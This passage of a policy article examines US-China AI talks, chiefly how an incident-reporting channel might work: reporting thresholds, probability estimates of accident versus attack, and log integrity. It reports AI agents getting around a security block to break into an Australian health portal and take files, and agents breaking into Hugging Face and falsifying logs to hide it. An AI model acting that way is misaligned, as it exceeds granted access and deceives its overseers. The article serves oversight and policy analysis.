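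Liu also calls on American companies to disclose more, because most of their leading models are closed to outsiders. This would put most of the immediate burden on the United States. He has a point, since anyone can download and test many leading Chinese models, but outsiders can't test a version that the People's Liberation Army has fine-tuned.

Some at CICIR oppose red lines, but Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wants limits on military use and a multilateral framework that could cap the competition or draw red lines around it (李, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*). The two views are compatible because a fixed line suits a rule that should never change, such as human control of nuclear weapons, while adjustable levels suit training and testing.

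### What an incident channel would need

The idea of an AI hotline comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet officials signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which was working by August. The AI channel was still not working in mid-November, seven weeks after the September summit, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters. Senior officials were contacting one another directly instead. Kevin Rudd, who leads the Asia Society, had told Chinese television by early October that he understood the channel was already running. He may have been referring to those direct contacts.

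Even with a working line, the two sides would still have to decide what to use it for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that the September texts do not specify which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 illustrate some of the difficulties.

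In June, an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian health data found a way around a security block, entered a government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. According to 陈, OpenAI discovered this only in August, during a review, and did not inform Australia until 10 September, by email. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a VOA article on the proposed channel.

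A government can only pass on incidents it knows about. The American analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious ones. If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within three days of discovering it, Australia could have learned of it in August instead of September. That would still have been about two months after the intrusion, so governments would also need to require companies to monitor their agents closely.

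China has only part of what it would need. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A newer framework lists the danger of models escaping from test environments, but it is only guidance. An agent that escaped from a laboratory before its developer had launched anything might therefore fall outside the binding rules. A company's duty to report also does not cover an army's own systems. The public learned of the merchant ship incident from journalists.

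Triolo expects one trigger for notifying the other country to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other resources there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because the published accounts describe no such harm.

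A low threshold could produce too many notices. If agents made 500 small intrusions a year, officials would receive about ten notices a week and might miss an important one. With a high threshold, serious intrusions could go unreported early on, because an intruder's first steps look much the same whether or not it later causes damage. The two sides could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and senior officials handling urgent ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would quickly send the countries' leaders anything that touched nuclear command systems.

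States would need a way to show that an incident was an accident. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power network, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An attacker could also lie through any channel set up to give such assurances.

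Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the United States to report a real accident within a day 90 per cent of the time, and to disguise an attack with a false report 45 per cent of the time. Once a report arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45) ≈ 67%.

If reports had to include records that an attacker could fake only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would rise to 90 per cent. An agent that can falsify logs makes such records less reliable. Developers could reduce this problem by storing the logs where the agent cannot reach them and giving a hash of each day's file to a third party. Investigators could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the file after the incident, but somebody could still have ordered the attack by other means and arranged for the logs to look innocent.

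A missing report would be dangerous too. On the same assumptions, if a day passes without one, the chance of an accident falls to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55) ≈ 15%.

Chinese officials would then be fairly sure that they were under attack. But OpenAI took around two months to notice the Australian intrusion. If developers would actually find and report only 5 per cent of accidents within a day, officials should put the probability of an attack at 63 per cent after a day without a report. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if governments expected prompt notice from companies that could not provide it.

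The notices would also contain sensitive information. A description of how an agent got in helps the victim repair the flaw, but it also reveals what the agent can do and perhaps an exploit that works elsewhere. Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how the two sides protect such information. At a Brookings discussion in October, Chan suggested starting with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

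### What wider declarations let others check

Other international efforts on military AI offer even less to monitor. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Under it, governments should let their own defence personnel audit the design and documentation of military AI, but foreigners get no right to see anything. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced voluntary principles. About sixty governments endorsed the Seoul summit's blueprint in 2024, but China did not.

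The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons could in principle lead to binding rules, but they work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans some weapons, including permanently blinding lasers. CNAS credits the success of that ban partly to its narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Using a blinding laser would also leave injuries that doctors could recognise in the victims' eyes. Breaking a rule about who must approve an attack would leave no such evidence, unless states agreed to record approvals and show the records to someone after a disputed strike.

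All three efforts can still help monitors indirectly. If a government publishes how it reviews new weapons, or what "human control" means in its own forces, monitors can compare those statements with its exercises, its procurement notices and the testimony of former officers.

### Trust-building or unverifiable promises?

Supporters usually defend these measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. Fujimoto and Benz explain that *confidence-building measures* reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without setting agreed limits. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that talks could help both governments understand the dangers of advanced AI, although September's modest results might be close to the most that relations allow. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow,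 2026) reported that former American officials argued in July that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing presumably knows this too and may send cautious people who have little to reveal.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful at the Brookings discussion. Asked whether arms control suited AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no", because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the Shenzhen understanding but warned in VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Trump said he and Xi did not discuss definitions.

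Without verification, the current measures are good enough for governments to ask each other about incidents, but not to justify weaker defences. A military planner who left a base less well defended on the assumption that Chinese drones always wait for a human would be taking a serious risk on an unwritten agreement. If the planner instead kept the defences and used the incident channel to ask about a strange intrusion, a false answer would do little harm.

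Promises that suit both sides also need less checking. Neither Trump nor Xi would want a program to start a nuclear war, so the Lima statement probably describes what both would do anyway. The promise about military decisions is harder to rely on, because an army may gain an advantage in battle by letting its software act faster than a person can. Liao says the People's Liberation Army has sought this speed, and Pete Hegseth has called for an "AI-first" American force.

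One practical advantage of the incident channel over the promises is that each side can test it without inspecting anything. Washington or Beijing could send the other an unannounced drill message about an imaginary intrusion, time the reply, and see whether the person who answered understood the question.
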